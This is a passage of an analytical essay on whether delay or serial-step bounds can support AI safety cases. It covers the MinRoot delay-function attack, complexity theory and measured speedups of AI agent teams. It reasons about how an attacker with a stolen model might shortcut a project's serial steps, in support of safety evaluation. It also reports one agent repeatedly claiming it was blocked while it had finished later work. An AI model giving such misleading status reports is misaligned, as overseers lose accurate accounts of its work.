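Biryukov, Fisch and colleagues (2024), in *Cryptanalysis of Algebraic Verifiable Delay Functions*, disproved the assumption about roots. Their attack uses the fact that the fifth root of a product is the product of the fifth roots. It works as follows, with 23 as the prime and 19 as the number whose fifth root the attacker wants:

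1. Before the challenge arrives, the attacker computes and stores the fifth roots of small primes. Modulo 23, the fifth roots of 2, 3 and 5 are 6, 18 and 11.
2. When 19 arrives, the attacker multiplies it by the fifth power of some known number, such as 2. The product is 19 × 32 = 608, which leaves a remainder of 10.
3. The attacker splits 10 into small primes, 2 × 5.
4. The attacker looks up their roots and multiplies them. The product is 6 × 11 = 66, which leaves 20.
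5. The attacker divides by 2 to undo the multiplication in step 2, and gets 10. This is correct, because 10^5 = 100,000 leaves 19.

The computation no longer needs a long chain of squarings. Most of the work now happens before the challenge arrives, and the rest is a few multiplications and many divisions that can all run in parallel.

With a 256-bit prime, step 3 usually fails because the remainder has a large prime factor. Only about one number in three million splits entirely into primes below 2^35. The attacker therefore uses 2^24 (about 17 million) groups of processors, and each group tries a different multiplier in step 2. Within a group, each processor tests one small prime. This version needs 2^54.5 processors in total and computes a root 42 times as fast as the standard method.

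Biryukov and colleagues then reduced the number of processors needed. One improvement accepts numbers with a single larger prime factor and finds its root in a huge lookup table. Another discards unpromising numbers early. A third version drops the multiplier and adds multiples of p to the challenge, which leaves the remainder unchanged. A single division by a small prime then shows which of the millions of resulting numbers that prime divides. The table gives the time per root in units of one modular multiplication.

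| Method | Processors | Stored table entries | Time per root | Speedup |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeated squaring | 1 | 0 | 256 | 1 |
| Small primes only | 2^54.5 | 0 | 6 | 42 |
| One larger prime, early discarding | 2^40 | 2^59.5 | 14 | 18 |
| One larger prime, multiples of p | 2^29 | 2^40 | 13 | 20 |

By these figures, about half a billion processors (2^29) could cut the computation from 70 hours to three and a half. The designers had claimed that even hundreds of octillions of times as many processors could not cut it below 35 hours.

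Adleman and Kompella had published a similar parallel method in 1988, yet several later designs, including MinRoot, still assumed that no method was faster than the chain of squarings. A developer who lists the steps of a dangerous task could likewise miss a shortcut published decades earlier.

The speedups come from a model that ignores the time processors need to communicate. All the processors must receive a new input and return a result in every round. To beat Supranational's chip, they must do so within 230 nanoseconds, the time light takes to travel about 70 metres. Heat is also a constraint. Biryukov and colleagues assume one watt per processor and estimate that a single machine could have at most about 2^40 processors, which would give off a terawatt. By comparison, the largest nuclear reactor produces less than five gigawatts of heat.

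In their conference slides, Biryukov and colleagues call the attack "obviously not practical with current technology", although it does not seem to break any law of physics. They ran a one-processor version of one variant, which found the correct root in 998 of 1,000 trials. This confirmed that the method works but did not test its speed. The attack is closer to practical for Veedo, a similar design with a 128-bit prime, for which 8,192 processors and a large memory might suffice.

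Even without a practical attack, the result led Ethereum's developers and another blockchain project, Filecoin, to put their plans to use MinRoot on hold. Designers could use a larger prime, which would require the attacker to have far more processors. For the version that adds multiples of p, the estimate rises from about 2^27 processors at 256 bits to 2^62 at 1,024 bits, if the attacker accepts a lower success rate. But Biryukov and colleagues warn that researchers have barely explored the field and might find better attacks.

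Nobody has shown how to skip any of MinRoot's trillion rounds, and even the fastest version of the attack would take more than an hour in total. MinRoot still has a minimum time, but it is much shorter than its designers claimed.

### Whether anyone can prove that a task is serial

After the failure of MinRoot, a designer might try to prove a minimum depth instead of assuming one. This is difficult because the proof has to cover every possible method, including those nobody has thought of. *Uneasy Lies the Head that Wears the Crown* (2026), a post by the computer scientist Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, describes the same obstacle to proving that certain problems have no fast algorithm.

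Computer scientists study the question by sorting problems into classes. P is the class of problems that one processor can solve in polynomial time, which means the time grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n³. NC is the class of problems that a polynomial number of processors can solve in time that grows no faster than a fixed power of log n. For an input of a million items, (log₂ n)² is about 400. Every problem in NC is also in P, because one processor can do the work of many by taking their tasks in turn.

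Some problems in P are P-complete. An algorithm that solved any one of them quickly in parallel could be adapted to do the same for every problem in P. One P-complete problem is predicting what an arbitrary computer program will do within a given number of steps. If NC and P are different, no P-complete problem is in NC.

Most experts believe that NC and P are different, but no proof appears to exist as of early December 2026, despite a year of remarkable results in the field. Computational Complexity's *VP ≠ VNP* (2026) discusses the most important of these results, an AI-written proof from Anthropic about calculations that use only additions and multiplications. Fortnow explains that the proof provides no technique for separating traditional classes such as NC and P.

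The post also mentions an older result that counts against trusting long chains. If a calculation uses only additions and multiplications, has polynomially many steps and produces a polynomial of modest degree (its highest power), it can always be reorganised to a depth of about (log n)². The result does not apply to repeated squaring, because every squaring doubles the degree.

Researchers also still find parallel methods for familiar problems. *Bipartite matching is in NC!* (Aaronson, 2026) reports a proof by five researchers that NC contains the problem of pairing up two groups of people so that everyone gets a willing partner. The question had been open since the 1980s. The proof matters less in practice than this long history suggests, because a fast parallel method that uses random numbers already existed.

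Even a proof that NC and P differ would do little to support a safety case. P-completeness concerns how time grows with the size of the input, and a P-complete problem might still allow a very large speedup. For example, a parallel method that reduced the number of steps to its square root would finish a million-step task in 1,000 steps, even if the problem were not in NC.

A small change to the problem can also remove the difficulty. Suppose a computer has to plan a complete exploration of a maze, going as deep as possible before turning back. The problem is P-complete if the computer must always take the lowest-numbered unexplored corridor, but a fast randomised parallel method exists if it may take the corridors in any order.

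*The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* applies this theory to AI. It proposes that many important problems, including reasoning, decision-making and predicting physical systems, require more sequential steps, not just more parallel computation. One of its arguments is that colliding billiard balls can simulate any computer, so predicting their positions is in general as hard to parallelise as running an arbitrary program.

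The hypothesis depends on the same unproved belief that some problems in P are inherently serial, and the paper proposing it acknowledges two further limits. The theory describes the hardest cases, but a parallel method may handle most cases that occur in practice. It may also give an approximate answer that is good enough to use. An attacker does not have to solve the general problem or find an exact answer.

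Proofs that a computation must be sequential exist for an idealised setting. A random oracle is an imaginary function that gives a random answer to each new question and the same answer whenever that question is repeated. If each question has to include the previous answer, nobody can ask the thousandth question before receiving the 999th answer, except by an extraordinarily lucky guess. Such a chain provably forces a delay, but no real function behaves exactly like a random oracle.

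However, the proof does not extend to a delay function whose result is easy to check. *Breaking Verifiable Delay Functions in the Random Oracle Model* (Guan, Riazanov and Yuan, 2025) proves that no function in this setting can combine a long delay, a single valid result and a quick check. In the simplest case, if checking the result takes s of the oracle's answers, a solver can find it with at most s² questions. If a check needs 100 answers, for example, the solver needs at most 10,000 questions, even if the intended chain has a million. The full proof also covers functions for which false results that pass the check exist but are too hard to find. A long delay with a quick check is possible if more than one result can be valid.

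Real delay functions must therefore get their security from additional mathematical structure, which a solver may be able to exploit. MinRoot's designers chose roots partly because they are easy to check, but the attack relies on how roots multiply together. Repeated squaring has a better record. Cryptographers have proved that, for solvers restricted to general-purpose arithmetic, finding a shortcut is as hard as factoring n. But nobody has proved that factoring is hard, and a large quantum computer could factor n quickly.

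The main evidence for assumptions of this kind is that many capable people have tried and failed to break them. William Gasarch's *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) makes this point about several hardness conjectures, and remarks that such failures are worth noting but are not mathematical evidence. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (Computational Complexity, 2026) reports that in October 2026 OpenAI announced a proof that another long-trusted hardness assumption, the Exponential Time Hypothesis, is false.

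### From puzzles to projects

LCS35 and MinRoot have exact, public definitions, and a solver succeeds only by producing the exact answer. A weapons project has neither property. A developer's task graph may list "develop a stable formulation" as one step, but this names a result, which an attacker may reach in a way the developer never considered. MinRoot's designers made a similar mistake when they counted computing a root as 254 squarings.

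A developer's task graph would also receive less scrutiny than MinRoot did. The Ethereum Foundation invited experts to meet and analyse MinRoot, and one of its designers, Khovratovich, helped write the attack. A developer could not safely publish a detailed plan for building a weapon, so many fewer people could look for shortcuts in it.

MinRoot also shows that a safety case has to specify the point from which it measures delay. The attacker computes the table of roots in advance, and only the work after the challenge arrives counts as delay. Someone with a stolen model could similarly spend months preparing designs, software and lists of suppliers before taking any step that others might notice.

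Physical experiments are in some ways a better source of delay than arithmetic. If nobody can predict an experiment's result, running it resembles querying a random oracle. The resemblance weakens as models get better at predicting results. It also weakens if an experiment has only a few possible results, because the attacker can then run the follow-up to each without waiting.

Suppose each round in the earlier project, which had six monthly rounds of cell culture, has ten possible results, and each result calls for different conditions in the next round. An attacker could run a round and all ten possible follow-ups at the same time, then do the same for each later pair of rounds. This would cut the project from six months to three but raise the number of experiments from six to 33. To finish in one month, the attacker would have to run every possible sequence at once, which takes 111,111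 experiments. With a random oracle, whose answers might be 256 bits long, even the first pair would need 2^256 follow-ups.

This shortcut works only if the next round needs only information from the previous one. If it needs the cells that the previous round produced, the attacker has to wait for them to grow.

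## Controlled experiments with teams of AI agents

Nobody has a complete list of the steps in a programming or research project, as cryptographers do for a computation they designed, so a developer might try to measure a serial bound instead of deriving one. They would give the same task to teams of different sizes and time each one. If the speedup levelled off at fivefold, the serial fraction would seem to be about a fifth. Several groups have run roughly this experiment with AI agents, which are instances that can use tools, for example to edit files and run programs.

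### Twenty subtasks and up to five agents

*Language Model Teams as Distributed Systems* reports a direct test of Amdahl's law. The researchers gave teams of one to five agents three programming projects: a library of mathematical functions, an analysis of sales data and a program for drawing images. All the agents in a team ran the same model, either Claude Sonnet 4.6, Gemini 3 Flash or GPT-5.2. Each project had twenty subtasks, each requiring one function. The projects came in three versions, which differed in how many subtasks had to be done one after another. The researchers ran every combination five times.

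They treated the share of subtasks in the chain as the serial fraction, so the three versions had serial fractions of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.8. They compared the measured speedups with Amdahl's formula. The formula assumes that only one agent works during the serial steps, but in these projects other agents could do the independent subtasks while one agent worked through the chain. A perfectly organised team could therefore exceed the speedup the formula predicts. The last column of the table shows by how much, assuming all subtasks take equally long.

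| Version | Subtasks in the chain | Independent subtasks | Amdahl's formula, five agents | Best possible, five agents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highly parallel | 2 | 18 | 3.6 | 5 |
| Mixed | 10 | 10 | 1.7 | 2 |
| Highly serial | 16 | 4 | 1.2 | 1.25 |

In the first experiment, the researchers assigned the subtasks in advance and gave each chain to a single agent. The speedups followed the order that Amdahl's law predicts. Teams gained most on the highly parallel projects and almost nothing on the highly serial ones, where they used on average 5.8 times as many tokens as one agent for a speedup of 1.13.

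Even on the highly parallel projects, the median speedup was only 2.19, significantly below the formula's prediction. GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Flash accounted for most of the shortfall, and Claude Sonnet 4.6's results, taken on their own, were not significantly below the prediction. All three models worked on the same task graphs, so the dependencies between subtasks cannot explain the difference between the models.

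In the second experiment, the agents chose their own subtasks, and the median speedup across all projects fell from 1.36 to 0.88, which means a typical team was slower than a single agent. Agents edited the same file at the same time, overwrote each other's work and attempted subtasks before the earlier ones were ready. In one run, three agents all claimed the first subtask, and two of them planned to round numbers to different lengths. The median number of failed tests rose from 4 to 19. Larger teams used more tokens but were no faster. The true results may be slightly worse, because the researchers repeated runs that exceeded the limit on rounds and excluded those that never finished. Only the self-assigning teams had such runs.

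One advantage of letting agents choose their own work was that a slow agent held up its teammates less. In a typical round, the slowest agent finished 2.6 seconds later than the average when the researchers fixed the assignments, but 1.4 seconds later when agents could pick up whatever remained.

These experiments support Amdahl's law for teams that have to keep to a fixed task graph. They cannot show what a team would do if it could change the graph, because the researchers told agents not to break subtasks down further, and the software blocked agents from claiming a subtask until the earlier ones in its chain were complete. But the researchers had specified every function's inputs, outputs and expected behaviour in advance, so without that block an agent could have written a function that calculates a variance before a teammate had finished the one that calculates the mean.

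In a run with four Claude agents, one agent reported for 13 rounds in a row that it was blocked on subtask 5, although it had already written and tested the code for subtasks 6 to 16. Much of the chain of subtasks was serial only because the software enforced the order.

### Accuracy under a fixed budget

A larger study compared ways of organising a team. Kim, Gu and colleagues (2025), in *Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems*, tested nine models on six sets of tasks, including financial analysis, web browsing and software repair. They compared a single agent with four kinds of team:

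- **Independent** agents work separately, and the system joins their outputs without comparing them.
- **Centralised** teams have a lead agent that assigns the work and combines the results.
- **Decentralised** teams debate among themselves until they agree.
- **Hybrid** teams have a lead agent but also let members exchange some messages directly.

Each team had the same total number of reasoning rounds as a single agent. The results differed most between financial analysis and PlanCraft, a test in which agents craft objects in Minecraft. The table shows average success rates.

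| Organisation | Financial analysis | PlanCraft |
|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 34.9% | 56.8% |
| Independent | about 55% | 17.0% |
| Centralised | 63.1% | 28.2% |
| Decentralised | 60.9% | 33.2% |
| Hybrid | 60.4% | 34.6% |

Compared with a single agent, a centralised team did 81 per cent better in relative terms at financial analysis, while independent agents did 70 per cent worse at PlanCraft. Financial questions are easy to divide because one agent can read company filings while another searches the news. Crafting an object in PlanCraft usually takes a few steps in a fixed order. To make a diorite wall, a single agent looked up the recipe, placed six blocks and crafted the wall. A centralised team assigned one agent to look up the recipe, another to check the inventory and a third to do the crafting, although looking up the recipe was instant and every agent could already see the inventory.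 The team used up its budget on messages about unnecessary work.

The other tasks showed smaller and less consistent effects. Decentralised teams did 9 per cent better than a single agent at web browsing, while independent agents did 35 per cent worse. All four kinds of team did slightly worse than a single agent at software repair. Kim and colleagues fitted a statistical model that identified the best organisation for 87 per cent of held-out configurations, but it explained only about 37 per cent of the variation in success rates.

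The study offers little direct evidence for a serial bound because it measured success rather than time. Its fixed budget is also more realistic for a company trying to spend money efficiently than for an attacker with a stolen model, who could give each extra agent its own budget. The attacker could also avoid the losses seen on PlanCraft by giving a sequential task to one agent and leaving the rest idle.

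### Estimating the serial fraction from a speedup

Engineers have a standard way to turn a measured speedup into a serial fraction. Alan Karp and Horace Flatt proposed it in 1990:

e = (1/S − 1/N) / (1 − 1/N)

Here e is the estimated serial fraction, S is the measured speedup, and N is the number of workers. The formula comes from solving Amdahl's law, 1/S = s + (1 − s)/N, for the serial fraction s. Subtracting 1/N from both sides gives 1/S − 1/N = s(1 − 1/N), and dividing by 1 − 1/N gives s.

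Suppose a team of five achieved the median speedup of 2.19 from the highly parallel programming projects. Then 1/S is about 0.457, and

e = (0.457 − 0.2) / 0.8 ≈ 0.32

An estimated serial fraction of 0.32 implies that no team could work more than 3.1 times as fast as one agent. But the researchers had built the projects with a serial fraction of 0.1, which allows a speedup of up to 10. The estimate is more than three times too high because the formula counts all lost speedup as serial work, even when agents lost the time waiting for a slow teammate, reading messages or repairing a conflict.

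The self-assigning teams had a speedup of 0.88 with five agents, which gives e = 1.17. That is impossible, since it would mean 117 per cent of the task was serial. Any team slower than a single agent has a value of e above 1.

A modest coordination overhead can make the formula overestimate the serial fraction. Suppose a task takes one agent 100 hours, two of which are serial. Five agents that split the rest evenly, with no overhead, finish in 2 + 98/5 = 21.6 hours, and the formula correctly returns 0.02. If coordination adds ten hours, they finish in 31.6 hours and the formula returns 0.145. The implied cap on speedup falls from 50 to about 7, although the task still has only two serial hours.

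The problem is worse for large teams. Rearranging the formula gives the implied cap as

1/e = S(N − 1) / (N − S)

When N is much larger than S, the implied cap is only slightly more than S. If 1,000 agents finish a task 20 times as fast as one, the cap is 20.4. A developer who used this figure in a safety case would in effect assume that the tested team was already almost as fast as any team could be. An attacker with a better-organised team could exceed the cap without removing any serial steps.

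Engineers can partly separate the two causes by calculating e at several team sizes. If e stays constant, a fixed serial portion probably limits the speedup. If e rises, coordination overhead is probably growing. But this test doesn't show whether another method would have a smaller serial portion. Lin, Pao and colleagues (2026) propose an Amdahl-style rule for agent teams in *Model-Native Computing Architecture*, but they describe it as a back-of-envelope guide that still needs systematic testing.

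### From 64 agents to 1,024

Experiments with larger teams have produced large gains in some cases and none in others. In *Agensh* (2026), Zhan, Song and colleagues had up to 1,024 agents rebuild pandoc, a program that converts documents between formats. The agents could run the original program but not read its code, and they had six hours and no internet access. No agent was in charge. Each one posted its planned work on a shared board, tested its code and merged it into the common version.

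A team of 128 agents passed more than 30 per cent of the hidden tests within 30 minutes. A team of 32 first passed that mark at the one-hour check and a team of eight at the 90-minute check, while a single agent was still below it after two hours. The team of 128 was therefore more than four times as fast as one agent. A developer who entered a speedup of four in the Karp–Flatt formula would get a cap of 4.1 on speedup.

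However, only about 60 of the 128 agents had started work after 30 minutes. Zhan and colleagues launched one every 30 seconds during the first hour so that fewer agents would claim the same work. Anthropic had this problem when 30 agents started building a game at the same moment, and 18 of them gave their separate copies of the code the same name. Staggering the launch is a choice about how to organise the team, but the formula counts the delay as part of the task's serial fraction.

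After six hours, one agent passed 33.9 per cent of the tests, 128 agents passed 50.9 per cent and 1,024 agents passed 55.1 per cent. The eightfold increase from 128 to 1,024 agents added only about four percentage points. Nobody can calculate a speedup for reaching 50 per cent, because the single agent did not reach that score in the six hours. It might have needed a few more hours or might never have succeeded. A serial bound calculated from the time one instance would need has the same problem whenever one instance cannot finish the task.

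Other large teams gained nothing. *Drop the Hierarchy and Roles* (2026) increased teams from 64 to 256 agents and found no significant change in quality. The average time rose from 10.9 to 13.0 minutes, and about 45 per cent of the agents in the largest teams chose to do nothing. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) studied agents that could help each other without losing anything themselves. Doubling GPT-5-mini teams from 10 to 20 agents cut their measured efficiency from 95 to 30 per cent.

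Such results could lead a developer to mistake a limit of the team's organisation for a limit in the task. In *Test-Time Compute Scales Better with Parallel Agent Teams*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave agents running a fairly small model 12 hours to work on problems where software could score every attempt. On all four problems where they tried very large teams, a team of 100 did worse than a team of 64. When they split the 100 agents into ten separate teams of ten and kept the best result, the score was 8 to 30 per cent higher than the single large team's.

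Agents in a team often copied a teammate's best solution, which helped small teams but made large ones settle on one approach too early. The message board may also have contributed to the decline, because it showed agents in the largest teams only the newest and unread posts. Wang and colleagues ran each of the larger team sizes only one to five times.

Teams performed worse with a manager on three problems. On one, a groundwater problem, the best of ten managed teams scored 68.4, while an average team without a manager scored 76.5. The workers had to wait for the manager and could share discoveries only through it. In the experiments by Kim and colleagues, however, teams with a lead agent did best at financial analysis. If a developer tests only one form of organisation, an attacker might do better with another.

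Coordination also depends on the model. Anthropic gave different models the same project, building a fantasy game over 12 hours in teams of 10 to 80 agents. As teams of Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Opus 4.6 grew, the share of their proposed changes that made it into the finished code fell sharply. Later models merged most of their changes. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview did this largely by staying out of each other's files, while Sonnet 5 did it even though its agents often worked on the same files. The finished games were all poor, so the experiment is better evidence about coordination than about useful output. Even so, a serial fraction estimated from the older models would have been out of date within a few model generations.

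Wang and colleagues also found a case where the Karp–Flatt formula gives a negative number. On a machine-learning problem, a single agent scored an average of 52.0 after six hours and 52.7 after twelve. Two agents working together for six hours scored about five points more. They passed the single agent's 12-hour score in less than half the time. This is a speedup of more than two from two agents, which makes the formula's result negative. Part of the gain came from having two attempts to choose from. The formula assumes a fixed amount of work, so it can't account for any of the gain.

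In one of their tasks, agents tried to exploit a known flaw in a web browser and earned up to 16 points for progress. Single agents averaged 3.75 points and teams of ten averaged 5.40. The best of ten teams beat the best of 100 separate agents by about 17 per cent. Wang and colleagues warn that tests of single agents may understate what parallel teams can do.

### Fewer steps and less waiting

Some experiments have shortened a chain that seemed fixed. *Streaming Communication in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studied agents arranged in a line, each working on the previous agent's output. If every agent waits for a complete answer, no two can work at once. The researchers instead had each agent pass on each reasoning step as soon as it had written it.

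Suppose A agents each write K steps of equal length. If they take turns, they need A × K step-times. With streaming, each agent can start as soon as the previous one has written its first step, so the last agent starts after A − 1 step-times and needs another K, for a total of A + K − 1. With 64 agents and 64 steps each, this is 127 step-times instead of 4,096, a speedup of 32.3. The measured speedup on problems from a mathematics competition was 26.9. A developer who treated each agent's answer as one indivisible step in the task graph would have concluded that no speedup was possible.

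A team can also need fewer steps than a single agent. In *AutoScientists* (Gao, Fang and Zitnik, 2026), agents improved the training program of a small language model, using five-minute training runs on one graphics processor (GPU) as experiments. A single agent needed 65 experiments to reach a level of performance that a team of nine reached in 34. The team wasted fewer runs because its agents criticised each other's proposals before running them and kept a shared record of failures. Even if a single GPU had to run the experiments one at a time, 34 would take about half as long as 65.

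Starting from an already improved program, the team found seven further improvements in 93 experiments, and the single agent found none in 100. The team's progress did not depend on the single agent's method succeeding.

Gao and colleagues also tested the effect of adding GPUs. Two GPUs cut the time per experiment by a factor of 1.52 and four by 2.18, which gives Karp–Flatt estimates of the serial fraction of 0.32 and 0.28. The estimate does not rise, which suggests that a fixed portion of the work cannot be shortened by adding GPUs. Gao and colleagues identify this portion as the time agents spend reasoning about each experiment. The implied speedup cap of about 3.6 applies only to adding GPUs to this system, and a faster model would raise it.

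Communication can also change what a group can do at all. *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* (Park, Kontonis and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on puzzle games whose rules players have to discover. A single agent failed one of the games in all 64 attempts. From that record, an evaluator could conclude with 95 per cent confidence that an attempt succeeds less than about 4.6 per cent of the time, and so that at least one of five independent attempts would succeed at most about 21 per cent of the time. Five agents that shared their findings solved the game in 65 per cent of trials.

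Across all 25 games, most of which no group solved, five communicating agents had a success rate of 8.0 per cent. Matching that rate would take about 33 independent agents. Independent agents did better until each agent had produced about 400,000 tokens of output, because the teams' work on coordination had not yet improved their results. An evaluator who stopped the test before then would have concluded that communication made the agents weaker.

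## What large agent runs did when they met a bottleneck

In most of the controlled experiments, researchers fixed the steps of a task before the agents began. People who run agents to get a result have no reason to keep a task graph that slows them down, and in two large projects from 2026 they changed the graph.

### Sixteen agents stuck on the same bug

*Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, by Anthropic researcher Carlini, describes a project from February 2026 in which 16 agents running Claude Opus 4.6 wrote a C compiler from scratch without internet access. Carlini wanted it to compile the Linux kernel. None of the agents was in charge. An agent claimed a job by adding a small text file to a shared folder, and if two agents claimed the same job, the version-control software made the second one choose another.

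At first the work was easy to divide. Compiler test suites contain hundreds of independent tests, so each agent worked on a different failing test. Once the compiler passed 99 per cent of the tests, each agent took a different small open-source program and tried to get it to compile.

Running agents in parallel stopped helping when they reached the kernel, because compiling it is one large job. Every agent ran into the same bug, fixed it and overwrote the others' changes, so 16 agents achieved no more than one. The speedup measured at that point would have been about 1. The Karp–Flatt formula would then have given a serial fraction of about 1, as if agents could never share any part of the task.

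Carlini removed the bottleneck with a new test harness, the software that runs the tests and reports the results. It relied on GCC, an established compiler that already handles the kernel correctly:

1. The harness gives a random selection of the kernel's files to the new compiler and has GCC compile all the rest.
2. It combines the results into one kernel and tests whether that kernel works.
3. If the kernel works, the new compiler has handled the selected files correctly.
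4. If the kernel fails, the harness hands some of the selected files back to GCC and tests again, which narrows down where the fault lies.
5. The agent fixes the bug that those files expose, while other agents do the same with other files.

Before this change, every agent that compiled the whole kernel hit the same bug and had to get past it to reach the next. With GCC compiling most of the files, a bug in one file no longer hid bugs in others. Agents could then work on the bugs separately until the end, when the new compiler had to handle every file without GCC.

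Suppose the new compiler mishandles 20 of 1,000 files. An agent that tests 50 random files will include one faulty file on average, and can isolate it in about six tests by halving the set of suspect files each time. If each of the 16 agents finds one of the 20 faulty files at random, the team will be working on about 11 different bugs at once instead of one.

The harness could not find every bug this way, because some pairs of files worked when the new compiler handled either one alone but failed when it handled both. In the example, a random selection of 50 files includes both members of a given pair only about once in 400 tries. Finding these pairs required a separate search using delta debugging, which repeatedly shrinks a failing case to find the smallest combination that still fails.

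Carlini, rather than the agents, devised the harness, and reports spending most of the effort on tests and the rest of the agents' working environment. This should give a developer little reassurance, because an attacker with a stolen model can contribute ideas too. The method also depended on GCC, a finished, trusted compiler that already did the job of the one the agents were building, and this is a more serious restriction.

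After two weeks and just under $20,000, the 100,000-line compiler could build a working Linux kernel for three families of processor, but some faults remained. To start up on x86 processors, the kind in most PCs, Linux needs a piece of 16-bit code no larger than 32 kilobytes. The version this compiler produced was over 60 kilobytes, so the compiler calls GCC for this piece. Carlini tried hard to fix several such faults without full success, and judged that the compiler had nearly reached the limits of the model's abilities. Reorganising the work had removed a queue but could not extend those abilities.

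### Ten thousand agents on Navier–Stokes

Mathematicians had long asked whether the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, allow a fluid that starts out moving smoothly to reach unlimited speed within a finite time. In September 2026, OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) announced a proof by AI agents that this can happen under a smooth outside force. The proof settled one of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) reports a dispute over credit. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster, who had been working on related problems with Anthropic's Levent Alpöge, questions whether OpenAI drew on their unpublished work. OpenAI denies having seen that work but cannot rule out that de-identified data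 from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models.

The official problem has four versions. Proving A or B would show that the motion always stays smooth, and proving C or D would show that it can break down. OpenAI gave A and B to some groups of agents and C and D to others, so nobody had to know the right answer before starting. It also encouraged the groups to try different approaches, which made them less likely to fail together. The agents succeeded with C and D, which allow an outside force. According to Scientific American's *AI may have just solved a million-dollar math problem*, most experts leave that force out when they state the problem, so someone who had planned only for the usual version would have missed the route that worked.

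Meanwhile, other agents were working on other open problems. In about 50 hours, nearly 100 agents solved one about the Euler equations, which describe a fluid without viscosity, or internal friction. OpenAI then decided that Navier–Stokes was the most promising target, moved agents to it from the other Millennium problems, and gave them the Euler solution. OpenAI also switched the agents to a further-trained version of the model during the run.

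After the groups had worked separately, OpenAI used its coding tool Codex to collect the most useful ideas from each group and passed them on in new prompts. A group of about 10,000 agents that had received these ideas found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first agents. Another model, GPT-6 Astra, then took 17 hours to translate the proof into Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step.

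The 10,000 agents wrote about 130 billion tokens in solving Navier–Stokes. Over 88 hours, that averages 13 million tokens per agent, or about 41 tokens a second. At that rate, one agent would need about a century to write as much.

The century of agent time is 88 hours multiplied by 10,000 agents, so it does not show that the team was 10,000 times as fast as one agent. The same calculation would give any team of that size a 10,000-fold speedup, however much of its output was useless. Nobody has measured how long one agent would need to solve the problem. One agent might have needed far fewer tokens, because it would not have had to exchange 2.7 million messages or repeat work that several groups did separately. It might also have settled on a bad approach and never finished.

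Even the figure of 41 tokens a second is uncertain, because many agents joined partway through. If the Euler work began with the first launch and nearly all the output came in the 38 hours after it ended, the rate was about 95 tokens a second.

The agents that OpenAI moved to Navier–Stokes started from the Euler result, so they could not have begun that work before the Euler group finished. The Euler group took about 50 hours but used only about 5,000 agent-hours, roughly 1 per cent of the agents' total working time. More than half of the run might therefore seem sequential when measured by elapsed time, as in Gustafson's serial fraction, but the share is tiny when measured by agent-hours, as in Amdahl's.

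Codex also could not combine the groups' ideas until they had produced some, and no group could use the combined ideas until Codex had finished. Finally, GPT-6 Astra translated and checked the proof after the other agents had found it.

Together, the search and the formal checking took 105 hours. If the Euler result and the checking were unavoidable and could not go faster, more agents could not have cut the total below 67 hours. Those conditions may not hold, because another group might have found a proof without the Euler result, and agents can write a formal proof while they are still working out the argument. Anthropic reports that its Claude models did this for many of their recent results.

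Other sequential work had been done before the run began. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* reports that OpenAI's effort and Buckmaster's both relied heavily on methods that Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa had developed over several years. Martínez-Zoroa introduced key techniques in a 2021 doctoral dissertation. An attacker can likewise start from other people's published work.

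The finished proof is itself a long chain. OpenAI's *Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes* first constructs a swirling flow that speeds up as it shrinks. This flow alone would need an outside force that grows without limit, so the proof adds small pulses whose effects cancel the worst part of that force. Further corrections deal with the remainder. The argument runs to about 165 pages, yet the agents found it in less than four days. As with LCS35, the length of the chain poorly predicted the time needed to find it.

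### Ways to reorganise a task

Both projects removed bottlenecks with methods that could work elsewhere. Carlini's harness used a reference answer to split up the work. This helps when a large job fails and nobody can tell which part is at fault. The team replaces most of the parts with versions known to work and tests the remaining parts a few at a time.

The method requires a trusted version of each part, and the old and new parts must work together. Most faults must also lie within single parts, because faults that involve several parts take a separate search. Someone inventing a new kind of weapon has no complete reference to compare with, though someone reproducing a known one might have a partial reference, such as published results for some of its stages.

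Another method is to begin a later step before the earlier one is finished, by guessing what the earlier step will produce. Vaccine developers have taken a similar risk by overlapping trial phases. OpenAI used a simple version of this method when it had some groups assume that smooth motion could break down and others assume that it could not.

In August 2026, dozens of Anthropic's agents wrote a computer-checked proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any whole number n greater than 2. In early attempts, the agents lost track of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Anthropic moved them to a platform described in *Prove2Me* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026).

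Large teams of agents usually edit a shared set of files. A change to one file can force the computer to recheck every file that depends on it, so changes have to go through a single queue. Prove2Me avoids this by storing each theorem's statement separately from its proof, so an agent can use a theorem that nobody has proved yet.

Suppose theorem C depends on theorem B, B depends on A, and each takes a day to prove. An agent working in order needs three days. If someone writes all three statements first, one agent can prove A while another proves B assuming A, and a third proves C assuming B. All three proofs then finish in a day. The depth falls from the length of the whole chain to that of the longest single proof, plus the time needed to write the statements.

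Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean* reports that the agents in this run proved the last open statement at 10 p.m. on the eleventh day. Within seconds, the platform marked as proved every statement that depended on it, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

Building a proof on assumed statements works only if those statements are true. If a proof relies on 20 of them and each has an independent 95 per cent chance of being true, there is a 36 per cent chance that all of them are. The agents therefore usually checked whether a statement was true before anyone worked on it, and caught several false ones early. On the last day, one agent approved a false lemma (a minor theorem used to prove a larger one), but another found a counterexample before any agent had written a proof that used the lemma.

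Working separately also led to duplication. Roughly two in five theorem statements in the proof files were word-for-word copies of statements in other files. The platform had checked each proof separately, so the team later had to recheck all 29,511 theorems together.

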